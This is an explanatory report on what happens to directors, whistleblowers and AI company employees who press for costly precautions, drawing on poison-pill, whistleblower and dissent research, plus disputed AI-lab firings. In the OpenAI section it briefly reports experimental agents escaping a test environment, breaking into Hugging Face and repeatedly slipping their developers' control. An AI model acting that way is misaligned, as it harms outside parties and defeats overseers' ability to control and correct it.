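If the market for directors works as Fama described, directors should be penalised for harming shareholders, not merely for adopting a pill. Johnson and colleagues tested this using the share-price reaction to each calm-weather pill. In the strictest comparison, pills with a below-average reaction raised the chance of losing a seat by 1.0 percentage point per standard deviation, against 0.2 points for the others. The two groups are equal in size, so these figures can be compared directly. The difference is only marginally significant, since a gap this large would appear about 7% of the time if there were no real difference.

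Pills also led to more departures at older companies than at companies within four years of their stock market listing, where there was no clear increase. Johnson and Karpoff had earlier found that takeover defences tend to help young companies and hurt older ones. But new appointments fell by the same amount in both groups, so other boards may not distinguish between them.

Directors lost more seats after pills that lasted longer than a year or that shareholders never got to vote on, and fewer after pills meant to protect a tax asset. This asset is a company's right to use past losses to reduce later tax bills, which it may forfeit if too many of its shares change hands. ISS is more lenient in its voting advice towards short pills, pills that go to a vote and tax pills, so some of the pattern may come from investors following that advice.

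The median poison pill adopted when no takeover threatened came with a 0.95% rise in the share price. Some pills in the costlier group must therefore have come with a small rise too, so they are costly only relative to the rest. The evidence supports the claim that directors suffer more for pills that investors like less, but the study doesn't settle whether those investors were right about the pills.

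Directors also seem to benefit from good luck. Those whose companies returned more than 63% in the year after adopting a pill lost few votes or seats. This fits the research on outcome bias, since the pill can hardly have caused those returns.

### Who gets the blame

American boards don't publish how each director voted on a pill. Johnson and colleagues could see only who sat on a board that adopted one, so they measured the penalty for being associated with a pill, whether or not the director supported it. If some directors argued against the pill, and other boards knew this and gave them credit, the penalty for supporting one is larger than the estimate.

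Outsiders don't seem to try hard to find out who was responsible. Members of governance and nominating committees, who might have had more say over the pill, were no more likely to lose seats than their colleagues, and their chances of joining a new board fell by less. An AI company's director who votes against a delay might therefore share the penalty with the directors who voted for it, which would give opponents a personal reason to fight the delay harder.

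Unlike non-executives, executives who sat on boards were about as likely to lose seats at other companies after their company adopted a poison pill as before. Both groups received fewer new appointments. Johnson and colleagues think a pill counts more heavily against non-executives because boards recruit them to protect shareholders, while everyone expects executives to want to keep their jobs.

Johnson and colleagues suspect that refusing a pill can hurt a non-executive director more than agreeing to one. They cite a 2010 working paper by Cassandra Marshall, which found that directors who left a board over an open disagreement with management lost 85% of their board seats over the next five years. A director who doubts a pill may therefore accept a small penalty from shareholders to avoid a large one from colleagues. Pay doesn't explain the choice, because directors who adopt pills earn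 slightly less from their boards afterwards than their peers.

### Directors who turned protection down

In 1990 Pennsylvania passed Senate Bill 1310, which had five provisions that made takeovers extremely expensive. Companies could opt out of some or all of them. In *New Evidence on the Market for Directors*, Coles and Hoi (2003) compared directors who rejected every provision with directors who kept them all. Those who rejected them were three times as likely to gain seats on other companies' boards, and 30% more likely to keep their seat at the Pennsylvania company.

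These differences are much larger than those in the pill study, but there is reason to distrust their size, because the companies that opted out differed from the others. *Who Opts out of State Antitakeover Protection* (Wahal, Wiles and Zenner, 1995) found that insiders controlled fewer of the votes at companies that opted out, and that these companies were less likely to have a poison pill already and spent less on research and development. Directors of a company with strong outside shareholders may be better connected or more sought after whatever they decide about a takeover law. Coles and Hoi compared directors across companies, which makes this harder to rule out than in a study that compares two directors on the same board.

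Still, the two studies have consistent findings, and Coles and Hoi add that the market may reward directors as well as punish them. The reward, seats on other boards, went mainly to non-executives, which fits the idea that other boards want directors who will stand up for shareholders. A careful director at an AI company could hope for a similar reward only if other boards also value caution.

### Evidence that the market is weak

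Other researchers have found that directors' mistakes do their careers little harm. In *Consequences to Directors of Shareholder Activism*, Gow, Shin and Srinivasan (2016) studied 1,490 campaigns by activist investors between 2004 and 2012. Directors of targeted companies were almost twice as likely to leave as directors of companies that were not targeted. Where the activists fought for board seats, 21.4% of directors had left by the end of the following year, compared with 12.5% at untargeted companies. But the directors did not lose seats at other companies, even when the activists had singled them out by name.

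This finding fits poorly with Fama's theory, which depends on a director's reputation carrying over from one board to another. It also fits poorly with the pill study, unless many of the extra departures in that study were from the companies that adopted the pills. Gow and colleagues say that an earlier study of fights for board seats did find losses at other companies, and that they couldn't reconcile the two sets of results. They also describe research in which directors who failed to win a majority of the votes usually stayed on the board.

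Johnson and colleagues list six studies that found little discipline of directors and fourteen that found a substantial amount. Counting papers is a crude way to settle the question, particularly when studies that find an effect are easier to publish. The studies may disagree partly because the directors they examined had done different things. Adopting a poison pill is a single decision that every director had a part in, whereas an activist campaign may be about years of poor results that the newer directors did not cause.

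Reputation also depends on who is judging. In *Paying the Price*, Bednar, Love and Kraatz (2015) studied how stock analysts and executives at other companies rated managers whose companies used a poison pill. The two groups imposed quite different penalties, which also varied with how much the media covered the pill, the company's performance, and how many other companies already had one. Bednar and colleagues concluded that penalties for questionable behaviour are harder to sustain than earlier researchers had thought, which fits with the effects on directors fading within three years.

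If the same is true of AI, an executive who delays a model has more than one reputation. The executive could lose standing with investors and gain it with safety researchers, and might care little about what one of those groups thinks.

### How far the comparison with AI safety goes

The argument for applying this research to AI is that directors are more likely to lose their seats when they impose a visible cost on shareholders for a disputed benefit. By this reasoning, directors who back a safety delay should expect to lose seats too, because a delay imposes the same kind of cost.

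The comparison between adopting a poison pill and delaying an AI model holds up fairly well on costs and benefits. If anything, a delay is harder to defend, because the company loses sales immediately, whereas a pill only takes away shareholders' chance of being offered a good price. Researchers can also compare investment and share prices at hundreds of companies with and without pills, but there is no such group of companies that delayed an AI model.

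The comparison with safety delays is weakest on motive. A poison pill can protect the jobs of the people who adopt it, so investors may be punishing directors for looking after themselves or the managers. A safety delay usually protects nobody's job and may well put some at risk. If suspicion of self-interest accounts for most of the pill penalty, directors who delay a model should face a smaller one, but if investors mainly resent losing money, good motives won't help much. The pill study can't separate these explanations, because the pills that cost shareholders most also tend to protect managers best.

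Tax pills are probably the closest match in the data to a safety delay, because the board has a stated purpose other than keeping its directors in office. Directors seem to lose fewer seats over these pills than over others. But a tax pill saves shareholders money, while a safety delay may mostly protect people who own no shares. Short pills and pills that shareholders vote on are also treated more leniently, which suggests that a board might meet less hostility if it announced a six-week delay with a clear reason and an end date than if it stopped work indefinitely.

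Shareholders might also object less to a safety delay than to a poison pill because of what else they own. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together held almost a quarter of Williams, and funds like theirs own shares in most large companies. An AI accident that damaged other businesses would cost these funds money even if the company responsible didn't pay for the damage. They therefore have a financial reason to want some precautions that a shareholder in the AI company alone would reject. Fund managers may not think this way when they vote on directors, though.

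Investors learn about a poison pill when the company announces it, and some have standing policies on how to respond. Dimensional, a large fund manager, has said that if directors adopt a pill without shareholder approval, it may vote against them at every company where they serve. An AI company's board can delay a model without telling anyone outside the company. A delay that outsiders don't know about can't hurt a director's prospects on other boards, though it can still hurt the people inside who argued for it.

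The sample is a poor match for the AI industry in some respects. Johnson and colleagues left out financial companies, utilities, companies headquartered outside the United States, and companies with two classes of shares. Two classes can let founders keep most of the votes while owning a minority of the stock, as at Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. Directors there have less to fear from ordinary shareholders and more to fear from the founder. Backing a delay could be far riskier for them than adopting a pill was for Dale Pond if the founder wants speed, but it may carry hardly any risk if the founder wants the delay. The same goes for companies where a trust or a non-profit parent appoints directors. The penalty may also be smaller at an AI company that is new to the stock market, since directors of newly listed companies showed no clear rise in departures after a pill.

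Even if the penalty carried over in full, an extra 3 to 5 percentage points a year, fading over three years, would probably cause fewer than one director in ten to lose a seat they would otherwise have kept. That risk is unpleasant but not ruinous for someone with another career. Protection from lawsuits would not remove most of it, because these directors lost seats and appointments without anyone having to sue them.

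The same odds can't be assumed for other people at an AI company. A chief executive who orders a delay could lose a full-time job, and the pill study measured only what happened to executives' board seats. A researcher who argues for the delay isn't in the market for directors. Shareholders don't vote on researchers, and a manager can remove one without waiting for the annual meeting.

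## What happens to people who report dangers or dissent in other industries?

Most people who might press for a precaution at an AI company are employees, and the research on directors barely covers them. Other research follows employees who report fraud or physical dangers, and three quite different sources put the share who suffer retaliation at about four in five. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found retaliation against 82% of employees who exposed large frauds under their own names. *Workplace Retaliation* (2022), a briefing by the EBCI Office of Internal Audit and Ethics, which audits a Native American tribal government, cites a survey that put the rate at 79% among Americans who reported wrongdoing in 2020. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, read the lawsuits of 897 employees who had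 first complained inside their companies, and found that 80% of the suits described retaliation.

All three rates are based on the employees' own accounts. None has a comparison group, so they can't show how many of these people would have lost their jobs anyway.

### Seventeen named employees

The 82% comes from a very small group. Dyck and colleagues studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and read about 800 news articles on each to find out who first revealed it. Employees did so in 27 cases, more than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator. Ten of the 27 concealed their identity, and 14 of the remaining 17 said that they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or seen their responsibilities change significantly.

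Five of the 17 cases also involved a suit for wrongful dismissal. Dyck and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had fired these employees for raising the fraud internally or the employees had exposed it in revenge for being fired.

The study has a comparison group for journalists, though not for the employees. Dyck and colleagues compared 17 journalists who broke a fraud story with 154 who held the same kind of job at the same publication. Within a year, 18% of those who broke a story had been promoted, compared with 10% of the others, and none had been demoted, compared with 12% of the others. Auditors, however, were more likely to lose a client if they exposed its fraud than if they kept quiet. Journalists don't draw their salaries from the companies they expose, whereas auditors depend on those companies for fees, and employees depend on them even more.

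### Following whistleblowers for ten years

Dey and colleagues had a much larger sample, drawn from lawsuits under the False Claims Act. The Act lets private individuals sue on the US government's behalf when a company defrauds it, and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Because every suit leaves a court record, the sample includes people whose cases no newspaper covered. Of the 897 employees who complained internally first, 37% said the company fired them, 16% described harassment and 6% described a demotion. Most said the company had ignored the problem, and only 6% said it had opened an investigation.

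Dey and colleagues used a professional networking site to trace the later careers of 89 of the whistleblowers. On average they were out of work for about a year. The next job was better in 31% of cases, equivalent in 21% and worse in 10%, while another 21% became self-employed. About eight years after the lawsuit, 58% had a job at least as good as the one they had held when they sued. But eight years is long enough for most people to have earned a promotion or two, so merely matching the old job could still be a setback.

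Dey and colleagues matched 86 of the whistleblowers with 86 people of similar age who had held similar positions at the same company at the same time. The whistleblowers' estimated income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower than it would otherwise have been, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year, and the gap was still there ten years later. In the first year they were also more likely to face court judgments and liens (creditors' claims on their property), but they were no more likely to go bankrupt or get divorced.

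The income figures are less reliable than they look, because Dey and colleagues used the median income of each person's neighbourhood as a proxy for their own. This measure would miss the loss if someone's pay halved but they stayed in the same house, and would record a loss if someone moved to a cheaper area for a better job. The matched colleagues also may not have known about the fraud, so the study doesn't necessarily compare people who reported it with people who saw it and kept quiet. Even so, this is the best available estimate of how much income employees lose by reporting, compared with similar colleagues, and it suggests that the loss is lasting but far from ruinous.

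Rewards may offset that loss. Dey and colleagues put the average reward at about $140,000, which would cover more than 20 years of the estimated shortfall. But fewer than one suit in five settled, so most whistleblowers probably received nothing and a few received large rewards. The money took about four years to arrive.

Only six of the 89 were senior managers, too few to draw firm conclusions about what happens to executives. Two of them took worse jobs and three became self-employed, yet as a group they seemed to have higher incomes than their matched colleagues five years later.

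### How fear of losing a job affects reporting

The people in these studies all decided to speak. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in unemployment benefits to study what stops others from doing so. When benefits rise, a worker loses less money by losing a job, even if the employer is just as likely to retaliate. After the increases, employees filed more safety complaints with the workplace regulator, which found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the extra complaints can't all have been frivolous. The rise in complaints was concentrated at companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation is more likely.

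*The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, another version of the study, estimates that a law that completely stopped whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. This extrapolates far beyond the data, since higher benefits soften a dismissal but don't prevent it. The estimate also leaves out people who stay quiet because they fear harassment or a dead-end assignment.

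People can die when workers keep quiet about physical dangers. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) examines the spread across American states of a rule that forbids employers to fire workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation for an injury. Injuries fell substantially where states adopted the rule, and its spread explains 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. Whistleblowing can't account for the whole effect, because employers also have a reason to prevent injuries when workers can safely claim compensation.

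Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, affected who exposed fraud. They could easily have missed an effect, because they had only 27 employee cases and several other reforms took effect at about the same time.

### Directors who vote no

Chinese companies, unlike American ones, must disclose directors' dissenting votes under a 2004 rule from the country's securities regulator. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) used these records to compare dissenting non-executive directors with their colleagues on the same board.

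Jiang and colleagues found 859 proposals between 2004 and 2012 on which at least one Chinese director dissented. The boards passed 92% of them anyway. But a no vote in effect blew the whistle. News coverage jumped, the company's shares fell by 2.0% to 2.6% on average, and the regulator almost always investigated.

In *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, Du, Hou and colleagues (2018) studied something similar, the formal opinions that Chinese directors publish on major decisions, and reached a gloomier conclusion.

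| Outcome | Directors who objected | Directors who did not | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the board before the term ended | 10.7% | 7.1% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Won reappointment | 44.6% | 55.6% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Still on the board two years later | 45.7% | 58.4% | Du and colleagues |
| Average number of new seats gained | 0.095 | 0.158 | Du and colleagues |

Both teams found that directors who object are more likely to lose their seat at the company they challenged. In the first study, the higher risk of leaving early was clear only among younger and less well-known directors. Dissenters with several board seats lost no more of their other seats than their colleagues did, so the early departures weren't a sign that they were retiring from board work.

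Findings differ on whether board seats at other companies make up for a dissenting director's lower chance of reappointment. Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters gained 0.15 more seats elsewhere over three years than colleagues on the same board. An 11-percentage-point drop in the chance of reappointment is worth about 0.11 of a seat, so the gain would roughly offset it. Du and colleagues found smaller gains for directors who objected than for those who didn't.

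Jiang and colleagues have the better comparison for this purpose. Du and colleagues mostly compared directors across companies, and the companies that drew objections were in much worse shape. They lost money on average, and 54% changed chief executive, compared with 34% of the others. Some directors would have left such companies even if they had not objected. Du and colleagues also report that the average number of board seats held by directors who objected fell from 1.59 to 1.02 within two years. But Chinese directors can serve only two three-year terms at a company, so they would have had to give up some of those seats anyway.

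Dissent also gave directors some protection against the regulator's penalties. At companies that the regulator had sanctioned, 44% of non-executive directors received a personal penalty, and Jiang and colleagues estimate that dissenting cut the risk to about 31%. The evidence for this is weaker than for the lost seats.

Not every early departure is a punishment. Yang, in *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice*, found that Chinese directors who dissent over financial reporting often resign soon afterwards, which may mean that they wanted to leave because of what they had seen. The same doubt applies to Cassandra Marshall's finding about American directors who left over an open disagreement with management. Most of the Chinese dissenters, by contrast, voted no and stayed.

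### A warning about concrete at Amtrak

An employee of Amtrak, the American passenger railway, raised concerns about a contractor hired to test the concrete in some of its tunnel projects. Amtrak later told the employee it was eliminating their position, and ended their employment when they couldn't find another job within the company. In 2017 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that investigates such complaints, concluded that Amtrak had retaliated against the employee for raising safety concerns. OSHA ordered Amtrak to reinstate the employee and pay $892,551 in back pay, damages and legal costs, according to *Employers Beware*, an article by the law firm Orr & Reno.

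Officially, this was a job cut. Companies cut jobs so often that a reorganisation is a convenient pretext for a dismissal, and one that outsiders find hard to detect. If the employee had taken a severance payment and left quietly, a researcher counting dismissals for whistleblowing might have missed the case.

An OSHA order is weaker evidence than a court judgment because the employer can contest it. But OSHA investigates before issuing an order, whereas the 82% figure is based only on what the people who complained reported. The agency has reached similar conclusions elsewhere in transport. It ordered Maersk Line Limited, a shipping company, to reinstate a seaman it had suspended and then fired for making a complaint, and to pay more than $700,000, according to the Department of Labor's *Why Whistleblowers Matter*.

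### People the samples leave out

Most known whistleblowers first raised the problem internally and failed to get it fixed. In an invented example, 1,000 employees each report a different problem to their managers. The managers fix 900 of the problems and penalise 18 of the employees who raised them. They ignore the other 100 and penalise 50 of those employees. Forty people then sue, including 32 of the 50 penalised after being ignored. A researcher who reads the lawsuits will find retaliation in 80% of them, although managers penalised only 6.8% of the people who spoke up.

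The real proportions are unknown, but something like this probably happens. Dey and colleagues had data only on complaints that ended in a lawsuit. Only 2% to 4% of the employees in their sample had used a company hotline. They suggest that hotlines may resolve most of the complaints they receive without a lawsuit. This can't explain the survey figure of 79%, which doesn't depend on lawsuits, but that figure includes whatever employees regard as retaliation.

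Some whistleblowers were already on bad terms with their employers. An employee about to be dismissed for poor work may file a complaint in the hope of keeping the job. Employers have an interest in describing complaints this way, though the description must sometimes be true. Most False Claims Act suits don't seem to fit it. When court rulings made rewards more generous, employees filed 6.9% more suits, and the government investigated them for longer and settled a larger share. If opportunists had filed most of the extra suits, the share that settled should have fallen.

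The most vulnerable employees stay silent, which creates the opposite bias. Ordinary colleagues might lose more than 8.6% of their income if they spoke up.

Researchers also have to decide who counts as a whistleblower. Dyck and colleagues leave Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the Enron whistleblower, out of their sample because the scandal was already emerging when she became known. They credit the discovery of the fraud to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*.

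### What may carry over to AI companies

Companies compete hard for skilled AI researchers, so one who lost a job would probably find another faster than the whistleblowers in the fraud lawsuits, who were out of work for about a year. But 35% of those whistleblowers changed industry for their next job. A nurse or an accountant can do that and stay in the same profession, while a researcher who wants to make the most advanced models safer can do that work from the inside at only a handful of companies. Elsewhere, the researcher could earn a good salary but would lose the influence they cared about.

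An estimate based on neighbourhood income is also a poor guide to losses among people whose wealth is mostly in their employer's shares. Losing shares the company has promised but not yet handed over could cost an AI researcher far more than 8.6% of a salary. An employee whose right to live in the country depends on the job could lose that too, and none of these studies measures that loss.

The finding about fear is likely to hold at AI companies, but the size of the effect will probably differ. Unemployment benefits are tiny compared with a frontier researcher's pay, so researchers would have to rely on savings, shares that the company can't take back and a firm offer from a rival for the same protection. If so, the staff most willing to object should be those who are already rich or leaving, and a company that hears only from them may wrongly conclude that everyone else is content.

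Fraud cases are a poor guide to many AI disputes. Someone who reports false invoices can point to documents and a law, and may share in the money recovered under the False Claims Act. A researcher who thinks a model needs six more weeks of testing is usually offering a judgment about risk, and there is no recovered money to share. The researcher is more like the Chinese director who votes no, or the Amtrak employee who doubted a contractor's tests.

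These gains may not carry over to directors of AI companies. The Chinese regulator made companies publish dissenters' names and reasons, so dissenters could win seats elsewhere. If an AI company's director votes for a delay and loses, the chair and the chief executive know, but other companies looking for a careful director usually don't. The director then risks losing the seat with little chance of gaining another.

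Outside firms that test models for AI companies may be in the same position as the auditors. They can refuse to approve a model without risking anyone's job at the company, but if the company chooses and pays its testers, it can hire a different firm next time.

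## Have AI company employees been punished for pressing safety concerns?

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, the researcher who dealt with the outside experts investigating its most serious accident, and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three say the company punished them for pressing safety concerns. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. At least five other people have lost jobs at Google, OpenAI or xAI since 2020 in disputes over whether safety was the real reason. Most of these disputes rest mainly on conflicting accounts from the employee and the company.

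### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for them and that Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR's report in late August revealed the scale of the attack.

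All three had also argued for precautions that could slow OpenAI down or cost it money. Korbak and Balesni wanted AI companies to keep their models' written reasoning readable, because people use it to catch misbehaviour. That could mean giving up designs that perform better but are harder to monitor. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up, and signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July open letter calling for it.

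All of them shared these views publicly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected some of their posts. In one, Balesni put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. In another, Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

Each of the three has described the reason OpenAI gave for the dismissal:

| Person | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
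|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Jasmine Wang | Reading an executive's email | She had needed the inbox for work, couldn't get the IT staff to remove her access afterwards, and told an executive when she opened a sensitive message by accident |

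Korbak wrote that nobody told him which messages were at fault or put anything in writing, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He believes the real reason for his firing was his months of warnings about monitoring, according to the post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In a joint letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the three wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). They also said they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and top executives. They denied being the source of a news story about new OpenAI designs that would be harder to monitor, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

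OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly on 9 October in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found clear policy violations and a breach of trust that went beyond anything in the letter. They declined to give details, saying that the company generally keeps employment matters private, but wrote that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI separately told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once.

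### Testing the two accounts

A changing explanation is one sign of pretext, but OpenAI's public account has been fairly consistent. It says the misconduct went beyond work with an outside group, as it did in its first statement to the Wall Street Journal, before the three published their letter. Korbak, however, says his managers mentioned only METR. That difference could mean that OpenAI was hiding its motive, or that its lawyers had told managers to say as little as possible.

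OpenAI's wording also implies that dealings with the outside group were at least part of the case against the three. Both sides therefore seem to agree that some contact with safety evaluators counted against the three, but disagree about whether it broke a rule.

It looks suspicious that three prominent internal critics lost their jobs in the same week. But Korbak and Balesni dealt with the same outside organisations, so a single investigation could easily have reached both. Wang's dismissal fits that explanation less well, because it was about an executive's inbox. A leak investigation might have led to email records, or managers might have looked for a reason to dismiss her.

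OpenAI had let all three criticise it openly, which counts against the idea that it fires people for their opinions alone. It counts less against the narrower suspicion that the company tolerated critical posts but not close ties between its critics and the outsiders who had just exposed its accident. OpenAI replies that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. We would need to know whether an uncritical researcher who sent METR the same messages would still work there to settle the matter.

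Past disputes have made many observers sceptical of OpenAI. Thezvi reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, and quotes former employees who saw a pattern. OpenAI's history is relevant evidence, but most of the earlier cases are also disputed, so they can't establish with certainty what happened in this one.

The three have asked for the details, and Balesni invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns to them in writing. If OpenAI did so and the three published the reply, outsiders could judge whether the breach was serious enough to explain three dismissals. The public evidence so far is consistent with a real breach, a pretext, or a real breach that OpenAI would have forgiven in someone else.

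### Pressure from Congress and California

Within weeks, twenty House Democrats took up the case in a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They asked him to protect whistleblowers at the company and to keep its pause on new models in place until independent oversight exists. The letter makes another dismissal politically riskier, but the signatories had no more access to OpenAI's investigation than anyone else.

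On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also blames the attack on a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

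The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", meaning its lawyers think they are true but haven't yet proved them. The suit relies on laws about unfair business practices and public nuisance, not employment law, so California could win without showing that OpenAI fired anyone for raising concerns.

The suit may still provide useful evidence. If the state obtains internal messages about how managers responded to warnings, outsiders could compare them with OpenAI's public statements. That may take a while, since the state complains that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies.

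### Devin Kim and Ryan Beiermeister

Devin Kim sued Elon Musk's companies xAI and SpaceX in a California state court in 2026, according to the law-firm article *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. Kim says that he became a prominent advocate for safety inside xAI and that the company fired him for raising concerns about its chatbot, Grok. He joined xAI in 2024 as one of its earliest employees, worked on post-training (the stage that shapes how a trained model behaves), and later led the development of research tools for Grok.

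A complaint contains only the plaintiff's version, so Kim's case establishes little more than that he made the accusation. Unlike in a dispute on social media, however, a court can order both sides to hand over documents and require witnesses to testify under oath. Kim filed the suit days before SpaceX's stock market listing, when bad publicity could be expensive. A sceptic might see that timing as a way to gain leverage. It could also encourage a settlement, which would leave the public not knowing whether the accusation was true.

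Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026 after a leave of absence. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister called the accusation "absolutely false", according to Landymore, citing the Wall Street Journal.

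Nobody disputes that Beiermeister opposed the feature and was later dismissed. LatestLY reports that a male colleague made the allegation. If he had nothing to do with the dispute over adult mode, the allegation could be a pretext only if managers exploited an unrelated complaint or somebody invented one. Both are possible, but employers also receive genuine complaints about critics and have to act on them. Beiermeister's dismissal would look much more suspicious if other OpenAI executives kept their jobs after investigations into similar allegations.

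### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute before the one in October 2026. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people.

Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview that June. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and had shared it with board members after a security incident. The company then gave him a formal warning. Later it fired him over a document about safety and security planning that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed the sensitive parts and that sharing such documents was normal at the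 time. He also said OpenAI told him that it had fired him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo.

If that last claim is accurate, OpenAI retaliated against Aschenbrenner even if he also broke a rule, because it would otherwise have only warned him. But he is the only public source for the remark, and OpenAI said that his concerns had not led to his departure.

Office politics may also have contributed. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had helped try to remove Altman in November 2023. Aschenbrenner also appears not to have signed the letter demanding Altman's return, which about 95% of the staff signed, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Firing him for siding with Sutskever would be unfair, but it isn't quite the same as firing him for writing a memo about espionage.

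Aschenbrenner described a specific reason for his firing, which outsiders could judge, and many thought it made OpenAI look worse. Thezvi suggests this experience may have influenced how the company handled the 2026 dismissals. If so, OpenAI said less about those dismissals because of the earlier criticism, which makes the dispute over them harder to resolve.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best-documented threat to people who criticised an AI company came from OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements. Until May 2024, the company told departing employees that they had to sign one to keep shares they had already earned. The evidence includes a memo to former staff in which OpenAI acknowledged that they might have been told this. OpenAI added that it had not cancelled anyone's earned shares and would not do so.

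Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign the agreement and expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, which was most of what he owned. After OpenAI changed its policy, he didn't have to give them up.

These terms applied to everyone who left, so they threatened a penalty for future criticism rather than retaliating against particular critics. OpenAI never took anyone's shares, but that is weak evidence that the terms did no harm, because the threat may have kept people quiet without being carried out. If nine people signed and stayed quiet while one refused, outsiders would see only the one critic, who kept the money.

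### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team. Gebru co-wrote a paper that warned of bias and environmental harm from large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Google's managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. Gebru asked for an explanation and said she would work out a date to leave if she didn't get one. She also criticised the company's treatment of women and minorities in an email to an internal group.

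Google replied that it was accepting Gebru's resignation immediately, and it cited her email as behaviour it didn't expect from a manager. It also said that the paper had overlooked relevant research. Gebru says Google fired her. Both sides agree that she set conditions and that Google ended her employment before she had chosen a date to leave. They disagree about whether the real problem was the paper, the email or her conditions.

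Mitchell publicly criticised Google over Gebru's departure, and Google fired her in February 2021. Google said she had copied confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. News reports said she had used software to search her messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. If so, the way she gathered evidence of possible mistreatment gave Google a reason to fire her.

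### Why employers so often cite information handling

In five of these eight cases (Mitchell, Aschenbrenner, Balesni, Korbak and Wang), the employer said the person had mishandled information. One innocent explanation is that safety researchers see sensitive test results and often need outsiders to check them, so they have more chances than most engineers to break a confidentiality rule. Researchers gathering evidence for an unpopular warning are also likely to collect documents.

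But confidentiality rules are usually broad, so an employer can enforce them selectively to punish critics without inventing violations. Suppose 60% of researchers break one of these rules in a given year, mostly in trivial ways. If managers investigate 2% of quiet researchers and 20% of critics, and fire everyone they catch, the company loses 1.2% of its quiet researchers and 12% of its critics. Critics are then ten times as likely to be fired, even though everyone fired did break a rule.

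Proof that the violation happened may therefore not settle whether the employee was punished for pressing safety concerns. Outsiders would also need to know how many other people had done the same thing, and what happened to them. Clearer rules would help too, because a researcher with written permission to send a document to METR is much harder to fire for sending it. In their letter, Balesni, Korbak and Wang asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

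### People who spoke up and kept their jobs

The dismissals are easier to interpret alongside the cases of employees who spoke up and kept their jobs. "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,386 signatories by Wang's count, including senior leaders, and Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of the staff at the leading AI companies. If signing had usually led to dismissal, hundreds of people would have lost their jobs, which would have been hard to miss.

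That is reassuring, but signing the letter was a weak test of whether companies tolerate dissent. Some of the companies' executives had also called for slowing down, and an employer has little reason to punish staff for agreeing with their boss. Signing alongside more than a thousand others was also safer than objecting alone. And the signatories wanted the US government to pace AI development, which would slow rivals too. A researcher who asks one company to delay its next launch by six weeks is asking it to give up time while its competitors carry on.

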